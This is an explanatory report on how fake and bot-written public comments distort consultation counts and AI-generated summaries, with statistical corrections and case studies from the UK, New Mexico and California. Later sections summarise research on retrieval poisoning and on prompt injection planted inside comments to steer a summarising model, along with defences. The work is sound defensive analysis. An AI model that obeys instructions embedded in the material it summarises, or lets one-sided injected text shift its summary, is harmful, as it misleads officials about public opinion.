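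The result on vape flavours is far less secure than the one on disposables. On flavours, 51% opposed restrictions and 47% agreed with them, a lead of roughly 1,100 responses if everyone answered. Undetected fakes making up 4% of the responses could have produced that lead. Nothing suggests that they did, but the filter that makes the disposables result convincing isn't enough to rule it out.

### Why the New Mexico count shows so little

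New Mexico received 17,419 comments on Project Jupiter's permit. Between 10,000 and 10,600 were form letters supporting it, and about 4,700, mostly opposing it, came from 17 internet addresses. Together, these two groups make up 84% to 88% of the comments. An agency that can't rule out that both groups are fake has to set its ceiling on e, the fake share, that high.

If up to 84% of the comments could be fake, support among real senders could be anywhere from 0% to 100% whenever observed support is between 16% and 84%. The form letters alone put observed support above 57%, and it could exceed 84% only if nearly all the remaining comments and a good part of the 4,700 also supported the permit. So in practice, the total is compatible with any level of support among real senders.

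Knowing which comments are in doubt helps a little, because an analyst can work out the result for each possibility. The table below is based on 10,300 form letters, the middle of Torrez's range, and counts all 4,700 comments from the 17 addresses as opposed. Bowling's account of Torrez's letter doesn't include how the other 2,400 or so comments divide, so each row covers every split from all opposed to all in support.

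| Which large group is authentic | Support among authentic senders |
|---|---|
| Both | 59% to 73% |
| Only the form letters | 81% to 100% |
| Only the comments from the 17 addresses | 0% to 34% |
| Neither | 0% to 100% |

Each group could also be partly authentic, which would give results between those in the rows. An official who wants to know which side has the majority must first find out who sent the two groups, and no method of counting can show that.

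Torrez's recommendations fit this result. He asked the department to keep internet addresses and timestamps, and to seek a ruling on whether the flagged comments should count towards "significant public interest". He also advised it to consider reopening the comment period if nobody can verify the records.

Future comment periods should produce better data. The New Mexico Environment Department (2026) announced in August that it would email any address given with a comment and ask the recipient to confirm the comment or report that they hadn't authorised it. The share of recipients who disown a comment would give a first estimate of e. But the comment period for Project Jupiter's permit had closed a month earlier, and when recipients don't reply, it will still be unclear whether their comments are real.

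### Correcting a detector's count

If nobody can ask the senders, an agency might run a detector over the file and use the share it flags as an estimate of e. The detector could be an account classifier or a rule based on timing and internet addresses. The flagged share will be wrong because the detector will miss some fakes and flag some authentic comments.

Medicine has the same problem when a screening test measures how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate and gave a correction. It uses the test's sensitivity, which here means the share of fakes that the detector flags, and its specificity, the share of authentic comments that it leaves alone. If f is the flagged share, then

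f = e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the fakes it caught and the second is its false alarms. Solving for e gives

e = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 30% of comments. The estimated fake share is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 33%. In a file of 10,000 comments, about 3,333 would be fake. The detector would catch 2,667 of them, miss 667, and wrongly flag 333 authentic comments. The flagged total of 3,000 is fairly close to the number of fakes, but only because the wrongly flagged comments offset about half of the missed ones. Deleting the flagged comments would still remove 333 authentic comments and leave 667 fake ones.

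The estimate is much less reassuring if the detector is worse at catching fakes than the agency believes:

| Actual sensitivity | Estimated contaminated share when the detector flags 30% |
|---|---|
| 95% | 28% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 65% | 42% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 30% | 100% |

The detector's output is the same in every row. In the example with 40% observed support, a contaminated share of 33% allows genuine support of 10% to 60%, and a share of 56% allows 0% to 90%. An agency that overestimated its detector's sensitivity would report bounds that are too narrow, and it could not discover the mistake from the flagged total.

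When few comments are fake, specificity matters more. If the detector flags 5% of comments and has a specificity of 95%, every flag could be a false alarm, and the estimate is zero. If it flags 3%, the formula gives a negative number, either because the assumed specificity was too low or because chance produced unusually few false alarms. The Bristol Vaccine Centre warns about such impossible results in documentation for software that applies the correction to medical tests, and adds that exact values for sensitivity and specificity are very hard to obtain.

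Sensitivity is even harder to measure for a detector of fake comments than for a medical test. A laboratory can measure a test's sensitivity on patients known to have a disease, and next year's patients will usually have much the same disease. An agency can measure its detector's sensitivity only on fakes that somebody has already found, which are likely to be the crude ones, and whoever sends the next batch can change method to avoid detection. A rule that flagged any response with three answers and no free text would catch nearly all the responses from the UK bots, but perhaps none from a program that filled in the whole form.

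Specificity can also change. If more people write with chatbots, or more advocacy groups forward their members' comments from one server, the false alarm rate may rise even though the detector is the same.

An agency can test the detector's sensitivity by writing its own fakes and adding them to a copy of the file, but the result applies only to fakes like the ones it wrote. A better approach is to contact a random sample of the flagged senders and another of the unflagged ones. If 30% of comments are flagged, and 89% of those and 9.5% of the rest are fake, the total fake share is 0.3 × 0.89 + 0.7 × 0.095, or 33%. This method requires no assumption about how the detector performed on an earlier consultation, but it depends on people replying.

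### What the California replies can support

The South Coast air district contacted about 175 people listed as senders of emails it had received. Five replied, and three of them denied sending the email. That is 60% of the replies, but with so few replies, the true share of fake emails could be much lower or higher.

One way to measure the uncertainty is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every contaminated share from 0% to 100% as equally plausible before anyone replies. Three denials and two confirmations update this prior to a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 3, which gives a 95% probability that the contaminated share is between 22% and 88%.

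Even that range is too optimistic, because it treats the five people who replied as a random selection of the senders. Either group could have been much more likely to reply than the other. If people whose names had been misused were six times as likely to reply as people who had sent their own emails, three denials out of five would imply a contaminated share of only 20%. If the real senders were six times as likely to reply, the same five answers would imply 90%.

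Without any assumption about the 170 people who didn't reply, the fake share of the 175 emails could be anywhere from 1.7% (three emails, if all 170 people sent theirs) to 98.9% (173 emails, if none did). These bounds apply only to the people contacted. Planning Magazine calls them a small subset of the emailers and doesn't mention random selection, so a higher or lower share of the remaining emails might be fake.

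The low response rate was a bigger problem than the sample size. If all 175 had replied and 105 had denied sending the email, still 60%, the same uniform prior would have given a range of 53% to 67%. The district could then have concluded that most of the emails were probably fake, if it had chosen the 175 at random and few of the denials were honest mistakes. Even 158 replies would have been useful. If 95 of them had been denials, the share of the 175 who would deny sending the email would have been between 54% and 64%, before allowing for sampling error.

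In this case, a better estimate of e would have changed the estimated number of real opponents but not the percentage opposed. All of the more than 20,000 emails opposed the gas appliance rule, so removing the fakes would still leave 100% opposition. But if 22% to 88% of 20,000 emails were fake, the number of real opponents could be anywhere from 2,400 to 15,600. That difference would have mattered to a board member who used the emails to judge how many residents cared about the rule.

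### Bounds or a Bayesian model

The uniform prior is a simple example of Bayesian analysis, in which an analyst writes down beliefs as probabilities and updates them with data. To estimate genuine support, the analyst would put a prior on both e and q, then combine these with the observed p to get a probability for each value of t. An official may prefer this to bounds, since "support is probably between 47% and 62%" sounds more useful than "support is between 14% and 57%".

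However, an analyst can measure only p from the comments. Many combinations of e, q and t produce the same p, so the estimate depends on the prior. Suppose two analysts look at the file with 40% observed support, and both believe that 25% to 35% of the comments are fake. One suspects the industry that opposes the rule and expects at most 20% of the fakes to support it, which puts genuine support between 47% and 62%. The other suspects the rule's backers and expects at least 80% of the fakes to support it, which puts genuine support between 8% and 27%. The ranges don't overlap, although both analysts used the same comments and calculated correctly.

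A prior that looks neutral doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an analyst fixes e at 30% and treats every value of q and t as equally plausible at the start. The model then spreads the probability for t evenly between the original bounds of 14% and 57%. The average, 36%, is only the midpoint of that range, though a report might present it as the best estimate. The comments fit 20% or 50% just as well.

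An analyst can detect this by running the model again on a file ten times as large with the same p. If the data determines the answer, the range shrinks by about two thirds. If the range hardly changes, the precision comes from the prior. Changing the prior on q is another good test. If the estimate moves from one side of 50% to the other, the analyst should report both results and explain which belief about the fakes produces each.

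Bounds require fewer assumptions, but they still require some. As Manski writes in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), "data alone do not suffice". Someone must choose a ceiling for e, and a ceiling of 100% would make the bounds useless for any file. Bounds also leave out information that doesn't set a hard limit. If an investigator has good but incomplete evidence that a trade group paid for most of the fakes, q = 1 and q = 0 shouldn't be treated as equally plausible, and a Bayesian model can take that evidence into account.

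Without a limit on the error rate, nobody can tell how far the raw figure is from the truth. For this reason, Horowitz and Manski were not convinced by the argument for reporting only the raw figure to avoid committing to an error rate. The same objection applies to an AI system that reports "60% oppose" without mentioning contamination. The system avoids stating an assumption about the error rate, but it leaves the reader to assume that every comment is real.

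A Bayesian model is most useful when an agency has collected separate data on the fakes. The best data would come from sampling the supporters and the opponents separately. If a share s of the supporting comments is authentic, and a share o of the opposing ones, then

t = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × o)

The agency no longer needs to guess q. In the example, suppose staff choose 200 people at random from each side and all of them reply. Every supporter confirms, but only 100 of the 200 opponents do. Genuine support is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or 57%, with a margin of error running from roughly 54% to 61%. With these 400 replies, the agency could estimate genuine support closely, which it could not do from the 10,000 comments alone, and different reasonable priors would give nearly the same answer.

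If some people didn't reply, the analyst could use both bounds and a model. The bounds would show how much the missing replies could change the estimate, and the model could include what staff know about why people don't answer. A large gap between the two results would mean that the answer depends heavily on assumptions about the people who didn't reply.

### Capping the weight of a group

Some methods try to limit the damage from fakes without identifying them. An analyst can cap the weight of any one source, such as an internet address, or of any cluster of similar texts. If a source or cluster has n comments and n exceeds the cap c, each comment counts as c / n of a comment. With a cap of 100, a group of 50 comments keeps its full weight, while each comment in a group of 10,000 counts as one hundredth of a comment.

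This would have worked well against the UK bots. If their nearly identical answers had formed a single cluster, a cap of 100 would have reduced the combined weight of their 90,835 responses to 100. Estimated support for restrictions would then have been 79.3%, close to the department's 79.6%, if the cap hadn't affected genuine responses. Nobody would have had to decide which responses were fake. But on a form made mostly of tick-boxes, many genuine respondents may also give identical answers, so a real cap would probably have reduced their weight too.

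In New Mexico, the majority would depend entirely on which of two neutral-sounding caps the analyst chose. With a cap of 10 per internet address, the 17 addresses behind the opposing comments would count for at most 170. The form letters came from about 9,000 addresses, so they would count for at least 9,000. Counting only these two groups, support for the permit would be about 98%. With a cap of 10 per text, the form letters would count for only 10. If the opposing senders each wrote their own message, all 4,700 messages would count in full, and support would be close to zero.

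Capping the number of responses counted from each campaign mostly harms genuine campaigns. In the UK's plain packaging consultation, only 2,444 responses, or 0.4%, came from outside campaigns. With a cap of 100 per campaign, these would outnumber the counted campaign responses unless at least 25 campaigns had taken part. The people who signed would have reason to feel that the government had discarded their views, even if every signature was real.

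In a smaller example from New Mexico, Sierra Club's *1,500 New Mexicans Agree* describes more than 1,500 comments its supporters sent in a few days opposing a proposed gas power plant for Project Jupiter. If an analyst treated them as one source and capped it at 100 comments, each person would count about one fifteenth as much as someone who commented alone. Many people comment through an organisation because they don't have time to read a permit application, and a cap would systematically reduce their influence.

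Dishonest senders can avoid a cap on similar responses more easily than honest ones can. To get 90,000 fake responses past a cap of 100 per cluster, someone would need 900 versions that the software treats as different. A language model can write those in an afternoon, and the sender can spread the responses over many internet addresses. But the cap would remove nearly all the weight of a charity that openly gives all its members the same letter.

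A cap also changes what the percentage means. In the mixture equation, t is the share of authentic senders who support a proposal, with each person counted once. A capped total gives more weight to people who commented alone, so it would differ from t even in a file with no fakes. An agency shouldn't publish it as an estimate of how many people support the proposal.

Caps are more useful as a test. An analyst can count the comments without a cap, then with caps on texts, on addresses and on both. If the same side leads every time, no single large group is responsible for the result, although many small fake groups still could be. If the lead changes, as it probably would in New Mexico, the analyst can see which groups matter most. Staff can then start by contacting a random sample of the people named in those groups' comments.

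## Summarising comments without being steered by them

An official can't learn from a percentage, even a correct one, why people oppose a permit or what would change their minds. The written answers contain the reasons, but staff may have too many answers to read. A language model can sort and summarise them in a few hours, but fake comments can distort its summary as well as the count. They can make one argument look dominant and crowd out others, and a comment may contain instructions meant for the model.

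### From thousands of answers to a list of themes

The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year. Its tool Consult analyses the free-text answers in three steps, which the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes:

1. Theme generation. For each question, the software looks for points that recur across all the answers and proposes a list of themes, such as "cost" or "road safety".
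2. Sign-off. Officials who know the policy edit the list. They can merge, split, rename, add or remove themes.
3. Theme mapping. A language model assigns each answer one or more themes from the approved list. Officials can then see how often each theme occurs and read the answers behind it.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) studied a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The officials who signed off the proposed themes found the task tiring and later thought they had changed the themes too much. When they checked the mapping, they marked 14% of responses as containing something the list didn't cover. Consult used its "Other" label for such cases only 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. Most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult produced before condensing it. The mapping step is therefore unlikely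 to recover a theme that is lost when the list is shortened.

Sorting comments with AI saves a lot of time and money. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses. Consult, an AI tool, sorted them into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

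The UK's Department for Transport built a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre for data science and AI. The tool runs several language models and assigns a theme to a response only if most of them agree. Staff also read a random sample of responses to check that the theme list is complete. The tool had processed 200,000 responses by the time of the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025).

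### How evaluators score the tools

Evaluators compare the themes a tool assigns with those a human reviewer assigns. Precision is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a resident objects to a bus lane because of its cost and the loss of parking. The reviewer assigns both themes, but the tool assigns only "cost". Precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.67. The Consult evaluations calculate this for every response and take the average, leaving out responses to which nobody assigned a theme.

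| Tool and consultation | F1 against reviewers | Did reviewers start from the tool's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Yes |
| Consult, water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | Not stated in the announcement |
| Consult, disability benefits | 0.82 | Yes |
| Transport tool, test on 11 questions | 0.75 | No |
| Transport tool, live pilots on 7 questions | 0.93 | Yes |

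Careful readers disagree about themes, so nobody should expect a score of 1. In the water consultation, the two groups of human reviewers scored 0.74 against each other, lower than Consult scored against either group. The UK government reported that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. That comparison favours Consult, because Consult had two chances to find a match and the groups had one.

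The test on disability benefits was much larger. For the Department for Work and Pensions, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. Consult's score was almost the same for respondents with and without a disability.

But each reviewer started from the themes that Consult had assigned and changed any that seemed wrong, typically in about 19 seconds. When two people edit the same draft separately, each person's version will often be closer to the draft than to the other's version. Consult could therefore have beaten the human benchmark partly because the reviewers were editing its draft.

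The transport results also suggest that analysts agree with the tool more when they see its answer first. The tool scored 0.75 when analysts had worked independently and 0.93 when they corrected its output. The questions were different, so reviewers accepting what was on the screen may not explain the whole gap. Even the 0.75 came from a test in which people had written the themes. The Department for Transport cites research by Francis and colleagues in which a model both wrote and assigned the themes. The best F1 score in that research was 0.45, because a theme missing from the list can't be assigned to any comment.

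The tools seem good enough to find the main themes in a large file, but not to rank themes with similar counts. On one question in the Scottish consultation, Consult assigned the most common theme to 318 responses and the next to 277. After the reviewers' corrections, the counts were 250 and 329, which reversed the order of the two themes.

### A high score on a contaminated file

All these scores measure whether a tool interprets comments as a person would, so a tool gets full marks for labelling a comment correctly even if a bot wrote it.

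None of these evaluations reports a test with planted duplicate or fake comments, so the scores can't show how well the tools handle them. The Consult evaluations on cosmetic procedures and disability benefits did not include such a test, and the announcement about the water consultation gives only how closely the tool's results matched those of reviewers. The transport evaluation's four questions covered accuracy against human analysis, accuracy in live use, demographic bias and human oversight.

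The closest thing to such a test was a separate analysis, in the disability benefits consultation, of responses that a campaign had collected through its own website. They answered open questions, such as how losing a disability benefit would affect the respondent's life, so they were probably not copies of a template. Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two sets of reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In a later round with a single reviewer, its score rose to 0.86. The Incubator for AI found this encouraging but did not explain the increase. The low scores at least show that a tool's performance on ordinary responses may not carry over to those collected by a campaign.

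Duplicates can also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose a tool scores 1 on 60 copies of a simple message and 0.5 on the other 40 responses. Its average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.80, about the same as Consult's published results. Removing the copies would lower the score to 0.5.

Machine-written comments may have a similar effect. Francis and colleagues also found that language models were much better at finding themes in survey responses written by AI than in real ones. The study did not test a mix of the two, but a tool that recognises AI-written arguments more easily might overrepresent them in its list of themes.

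Human checks don't remove the problem either. If staff read a random sample of 200 responses from a file that is 76% fake, about 152 of them will be fake. Staff may then approve a list of themes because it accurately describes these mostly fake responses.

### What happens to minority opinions

A summary has less room than a table of themes, so a model has to leave things out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) presents *DeliberationBank*, a dataset for testing how well summaries represent the people whose opinions they cover, built with 7,500 participants in the United States.

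The researchers asked 3,000 people for written opinions, 300 on each of ten questions. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries from samples of those opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and rated how well a summary represented it. They also rated whether the summary was informative, neutral and suitable for policymaking. The researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models. Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but hardly at all after that.

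To test how well summaries represent minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They asked respondents whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI.

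The researchers then used software to pick out unusual opinions, regardless of what the commenters thought of them. Most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. When the researchers chose people at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain why the models represented minority opinions less well.

The effect is fairly small, and the ratings of the model that measured it correlated only moderately with those of human raters (about 0.48). Neither definition of a minority quite matches what an official would mean by the word, because some people wrongly believe that few others share their opinion, and someone with an unusual argument may hold the majority opinion. But the results suggest that a model is more likely to overlook opinions that are rare in its input or that people express hesitantly.

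Fake comments can make a majority opinion look like a minority one. Suppose 1,000 residents respond to a plan to close a library, and 700 want to keep it open. Someone then sends 2,000 fake comments in favour of closure. Only 700 of the 3,000 comments, or 23%, now support keeping the library. Even an accurate summary would describe this as a minority position, and a model that neglects minority views might reduce it to half a sentence.

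Less common arguments could disappear. If 100 of the residents mention that the library has the only free computers in town, their share falls from 10% to 3.3%. The Incubator for AI left themes below 5% out of its comparison of rankings, which is reasonable for an evaluation, but a summary with the same cut-off would omit the computers.

### Accurate but one-sided material

Fake comments can mislead a model even when they contain no false statements. Two studies tested this on retrieval-augmented generation. In these systems, software searches a collection for passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. An official who types "What do people say about the cost?" into a chat tool for a comment file may be using such a system. Neither study tested summaries of public comments.

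Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, added accurate but one-sided passages to a collection and compared three language models' answers before and after. Their main dataset had 452 questions on contested subjects. All three models shifted towards the side the added passages favoured, and more passages produced a bigger shift. The effect was weaker on questions with a nearly factual answer.

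Fact-checking did not expose the added passages. An automated fact-checker found support for 73% to 79% of the sentences it could assess in them, compared with 63% in the ordinary passages. Existing methods that favour a variety of perspectives helped, but they still let through more than 19% of the added passages when there were five or ten of them, and they also filtered out many of the useful passages.

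Wu and Saxena's own filter looks for passages that are both unusually relevant to the question and strongly one-sided. It reduced the bias in the answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6, depending on the model and dataset. Even without an attack, the search found fewer of the relevant passages with the filter on, and recall fell from 0.64 to 0.56. Recall would probably fall further in a consultation, where people are invited to take a side. The filter might flag a shopkeeper's three angry paragraphs about exactly the question asked as an attack.

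*DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a less direct form of manipulation, which targets the many questions around a subject as well as the obvious one. The dataset had 5,843 questions on 40 subjects. Adding a small number of documents moved the answer in the intended direction for between 12% and 33% of the questions, depending mostly on the search software.

Some of that movement was probably chance, since models often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. With one search system, an older attack tested for comparison got its documents to the model for only about 1% of questions, yet 4% to 6% of the answers still moved in the intended direction. This makes DiscourseFlip's lowest results less impressive than they look, but chance can't plausibly explain 33%.

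Gong and colleagues also ran an experiment with 81 students in three groups. Students who used an unmanipulated system hardly changed their opinions of Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James. In a second group, which used the manipulated system, 52% moved in the intended direction. The third group was asked to look for manipulation, and only 22% correctly identified the target for Biden and 7% for James. These percentages are rough because each group had only about 27 students, but they are a reason not to rely on officials to notice a slanted summary.

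None of the defences tested was enough to stop the attack. Rewording the user's question reduced the average shift in the answers from 19% to 15%, and reordering the search results reduced it from 43% to 31% in a separate test. Rewriting the retrieved documents in neutral language helped only a little, because the arguments and facts stayed the same. Instructing the model to remain neutral on the target subject worked best, but the attack still kept about 45% of its effect.

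These attacks need few documents because the search gives the model only a handful of passages, so a few fakes can make up most of them. A tool that reads every comment is harder to sway this way, because someone would need enough fakes to change the balance of the whole file. That is difficult in a consultation with 100,000 real responses but easy in one with 200. Staff may use both kinds of tool, one to summarise the whole file and another to answer follow-up questions by searching it.

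### Instructions inside a comment

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model may obey as an instruction instead of reading as data. A person reading a comment containing such text would see an odd sentence and move on, but a model might change its summary of everyone else's comments. Checking commenters' identities doesn't prevent this, because a real person can put such text in an authentic comment.

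Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studied prompt injection in a setting close to a consultation. The data came from a 2023 experiment in the UK. Groups of about five people wrote opinions on public questions such as the minimum wage, and a language model drafted a statement the group could agree on. Gudiño-Rosero took a sample covering 62 yes-or-no questions, added instructions to some of the inputs, and checked whether the model's statement still matched the majority's position.

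Standard models were widely vulnerable to being steered, especially when a group was almost evenly divided. They were also easier to push towards positions matching the manifestos of unionist conservative parties than towards those of left-wing pro-independence parties. If the same holds for large consultations, the risk is greatest when opinion is closely divided, as on the UK question about vape flavours, which is also when the summary matters most.

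The defence combined a detector for injected instructions, a step that converted opinions into a structured form, and further training that taught the model to follow the majority. It substantially reduced the number of statements that took the wrong side, and it worked better than the alternatives tested. But the attacks came from a fixed set of 40 fairly simple texts, and Gudiño-Rosero warns that better detectors may lead to more sophisticated attacks.

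A detector can also flag ordinary comments by mistake. Software that looks for commands might flag "Ignore the industry's figures and reject this rule," even though the citizen who wrote it is giving officials advice, which is what a consultation is for. Staff should therefore read flagged comments themselves rather than let the system delete them automatically.

With five participants, one comment is a fifth of the model's input. In a real consultation it might be one of 10,000, but an injected instruction, unlike a flood of fake comments, doesn't depend on volume. If the model reads 500 comments at once, an instruction in one of them could affect how it describes the other 499.

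### Sixty copies of one message

The simplest safeguard against a flood is to group similar comments before summarising them. Suppose a council proposes to close the road outside a primary school to cars each morning. It receives 100 comments, 60 of which are reworded copies of one message about lost trade for nearby shops:

| Argument | Comments | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby shops will lose trade | 62, including the 60 copies | Against |
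| Children will be safer | 24 | For |
| Disabled parents need to park close by | 9 | Against |
| Traffic will move to the next street | 5 | Against |

If a model reads all 100 comments together, it might write: "Most respondents opposed the closure, mainly because it would harm local shops. Some supported it on safety grounds." Both sentences are true, and the model could have labelled every comment correctly. But the summary leaves out disabled parents and the next street, which come up in 14 of the 40 comments that aren't copies.

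With grouping, software first sorts the comments by meaning, and staff read some from each group. They notice that 60 of the 62 comments about shops make the same points in different words. The model then summarises each group separately, and the council's report might say:

"Supporters said children would be safer. Opponents said shops would lose trade, disabled parents need to park nearby, and traffic would move to the next street. Sixty comments about shops appear to be versions of one message, and we have not confirmed who sent them. Of the other 40 comments, 24 supported the closure."

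The council now has all four arguments and knows that support is 24% if all the copies are authentic and 60% if none are. It should still look into the effect on shops, whoever sent the 60 comments.

Grouping works less well if the sender also varies the arguments, which Yao's experiments suggest is easy. If the 60 comments gave six invented reasons, ten times each, they would form six groups, and a summary that gave every group equal space would contain more fake arguments than real ones. Equal space protects against repetition, but a sender can still gain space by inventing more arguments. Staff would have to compare the groups' submission records to see whether they had a common source.

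The Independent Water Commission used a form of grouping in the water consultation, where 48,345 of the 50,114 responses came through four campaigns. In a separate section, it summarised 970 responses that used a single template, along with another campaign's survey that didn't match the official questions. Where a campaign had asked the official questions, the Commission merged the answers into the main results and noted that the campaign had greatly increased their number.

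That approach is open and treats the campaigns as legitimate, but merged totals mostly describe the campaigns' supporters. For example, one campaign supplied 24,340 answers to the question about what capacity people were responding in, while the official routes supplied 1,650. The Commission reported those results separately, which is more useful because readers can see both groups. Nobody appears to have tested whether this kind of reporting leads officials to better decisions.

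### Keeping arguments apart from counts

Officials often want a summary to show how common each argument was. The Department for Transport tells staff to write "a dominant view was" instead of "47% of respondents felt", because people choose whether to respond to a consultation and analysts make coding errors. This avoids false precision but doesn't help with contamination. In the school example, "a dominant view was that shops would lose trade" is just as misleading as "62%".

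A summary is safer if it keeps the arguments separate from the counts. The model lists the distinct arguments without words such as "most", "many" or "few". Ordinary software then counts the comments behind each argument and shows how many belong to a suspicious group. If investigators later establish that the group was fake, staff can correct the table without rewriting the list. An argument that appears only in the fake comments can stay on the list, marked as such, if it raises a point worth checking.

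This makes sense given how the tools work, but the evaluations above did not test it. Some officials may also find a list without quantities hard to use, because it puts a concern shared by thousands of people next to one raised by a single person. They can consult the table, as long as anyone who copies its numbers into a briefing includes its warnings too.

### Linking claims to comments

Officials also need to be able to check a summary against its sources. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (*Traceable by Design*, 2026) built a system for this and tried it on the European Commission's consultation about a planned Digital Fairness Act, which would update online consumer protection. The system processed 4,322 of the 4,325 responses the Commission received.

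The system splits long documents into paragraphs and treats each short web response as a single unit. A language model then identifies the topics in each paragraph or short response and must copy at least one exact quotation to support each topic. The system produced 15,368 topic labels with 20,951 quotations. A reader can click from any topic to the quotation, the paragraph and the full response.

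When the researchers compared the quotations with the original texts, 99.1% matched. Nearly 200 did not, and the model may have invented some of them. Software can find mismatched quotations automatically, so an agency could remove them before anyone relies on them.

A matching quotation proves only that the words are in the response. The model may still have chosen the wrong topic, and the response may have come from a bot. The researchers leave a systematic check of topic quality for later work, and they did not compare the system with human readers or test it with fake input.

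The link still helps investigate contamination if the agency has kept the submission records. In the school example, an official could click on the claim about shops, open the 62 comments behind it and see when and from where each one arrived. With an ordinary summary, she would have to search the whole file to find the comments behind the claim.

### Reading each comment separately

Bertaglia and colleagues' system also gives the model one piece of text at a time, which limits what a prompt injection can do. If the model obeys an instruction in a comment, it may label that comment wrongly, but the instruction can't affect the labels of other comments. An agency can limit the damage further by accepting only answers from a fixed list of themes.

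When the model works this way, it can't keep its labels consistent across texts. On the Digital Fairness Act, it invented 1,458 topic labels beyond the seven the researchers had supplied. Many were near-duplicates, such as "Payment Processor Censorship" and "Payment Processor Pressure". The researchers used software and some manual review to reduce them to 224. A fixed list would have avoided this clean-up but missed unexpected concerns such as age verification.

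An injected instruction can get through when the results are combined. Quotations are especially risky because they reproduce any instruction in the quoted text. The model that writes the final summary should therefore receive approved theme names and short descriptions that staff have checked. Ordinary software can add the quotations afterwards for people to read.

The model that reads the comments also shouldn't be able to send emails, delete records, browse the web or change the totals. Then, if an instruction in a comment gets past every other check, the worst result is a bad label or paragraph, which staff can correct. The danger is much greater when a model can act on what it reads, for instance by trading shares.

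Reading comments separately should help, but no one has directly measured how much it helps in a consultation. The closest test is Gudiño-Rosero's defence, which combined structured opinions with a detector and extra training. An agency could run its own test by planting a few harmless instructions in a copy of the file and checking whether any other comment's label changes.

### Summaries with and without the suspicious comments

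When staff suspect that a group of comments is fake but can't prove it, they can ask for one summary of all the comments and another that leaves out the group. If both summaries contain the same arguments, officials can use that list of arguments without waiting for an investigation. If an argument appears in only one summary, staff know which comments to examine.

A model may produce different summaries from the same input, so staff should summarise the comments several times both with and without the suspicious ones. They should also remove a random set of comments of the same size and see how much the summary changes, much as DeliberationBank compared minorities with random groups. If removing the suspicious comments changes the summary no more than removing random ones does, the suspicious group probably had little influence.

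Suppose the council in the school example did this. Removing the 60 copies would leave only two comments making the shop argument, and would bring the arguments about disabled parents and the next street into the summary. Removing 60 comments at random would usually leave the shop argument on top. The council would then know that the copies had shaped the original summary, but not whether real residents had sent them.

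Staff could summarise New Mexico's Project Jupiter comments with and without each of the two large groups, then compare the results. The summaries might contain much the same arguments about air quality, jobs and water, even if they showed very different levels of support for the permit. In that case, the Environment Department could start answering the arguments while investigators were still working out who sent the comments.

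## Brand monitoring, nowcasting and automated trading

A firm that monitors social media works with data that keeps changing as new posts arrive, people delete old ones and platforms remove accounts. New Mexico's Environment Department, by contrast, can take months to find out who sent its comments, because the comment period is over and the file no longer changes. Many social media users post under pseudonyms, so the firm usually can't contact a random sample of them to ask whether they wrote the posts. A consultation form may have a box for "oppose", but the firm hasn't asked users a question, so it has to use software to infer whether a joke about a restaurant is a complaint.

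There is also less time to check the data. A public relations team may have to respond within hours, and a trading program may act within seconds. Their responses then change the data. When a company apologises, people post about the apology, and the monitor counts those posts as well.

### Cracker Barrel's new logo

Cracker Barrel is an American chain of 660 country-style restaurants. On 19 August 2025 it introduced a logo that showed only its name, without the words "Old Country Store" or the drawing of an older man in overalls beside a barrel. Critics on social media called the change "woke" and a loss of tradition. Fortune (2025) reported that Donald Trump Jr. joined the critics, some people threatened a boycott, and the rival chain Steak n' Shake mocked the new design. The backlash briefly wiped nearly $100 million off the company's market value, according to *Cracker Barrel's first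 rebrand in nearly 50 years backfired* (Lake, 2025).

On Monday 25 August the company apologised but did not promise to change the logo. On Tuesday morning President Trump wrote that it should bring back the old one, and called customer response "the ultimate Poll". The company did so that evening, according to *Trump wishes Cracker Barrel ‘Good luck into the future’* (Durbin, 2025).

The social media backlash against Cracker Barrel was a poor measure of customer opinion, partly because some of it was automated. PeakMetrics, which sells social media monitoring, looked for bots among posts on X, and Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say* added details from the firm's report. Cyabra, another detection firm, counted fake profiles instead of posts in *Cracker Barrel Backlash Amplified by Fake Profiles*.

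| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Share judged automated or fake |
|---|---|---|
| PeakMetrics | 52,000 posts from the first 24 hours | 44.5% |
| PeakMetrics | About 1,000 first-day posts calling for a boycott | 49% |
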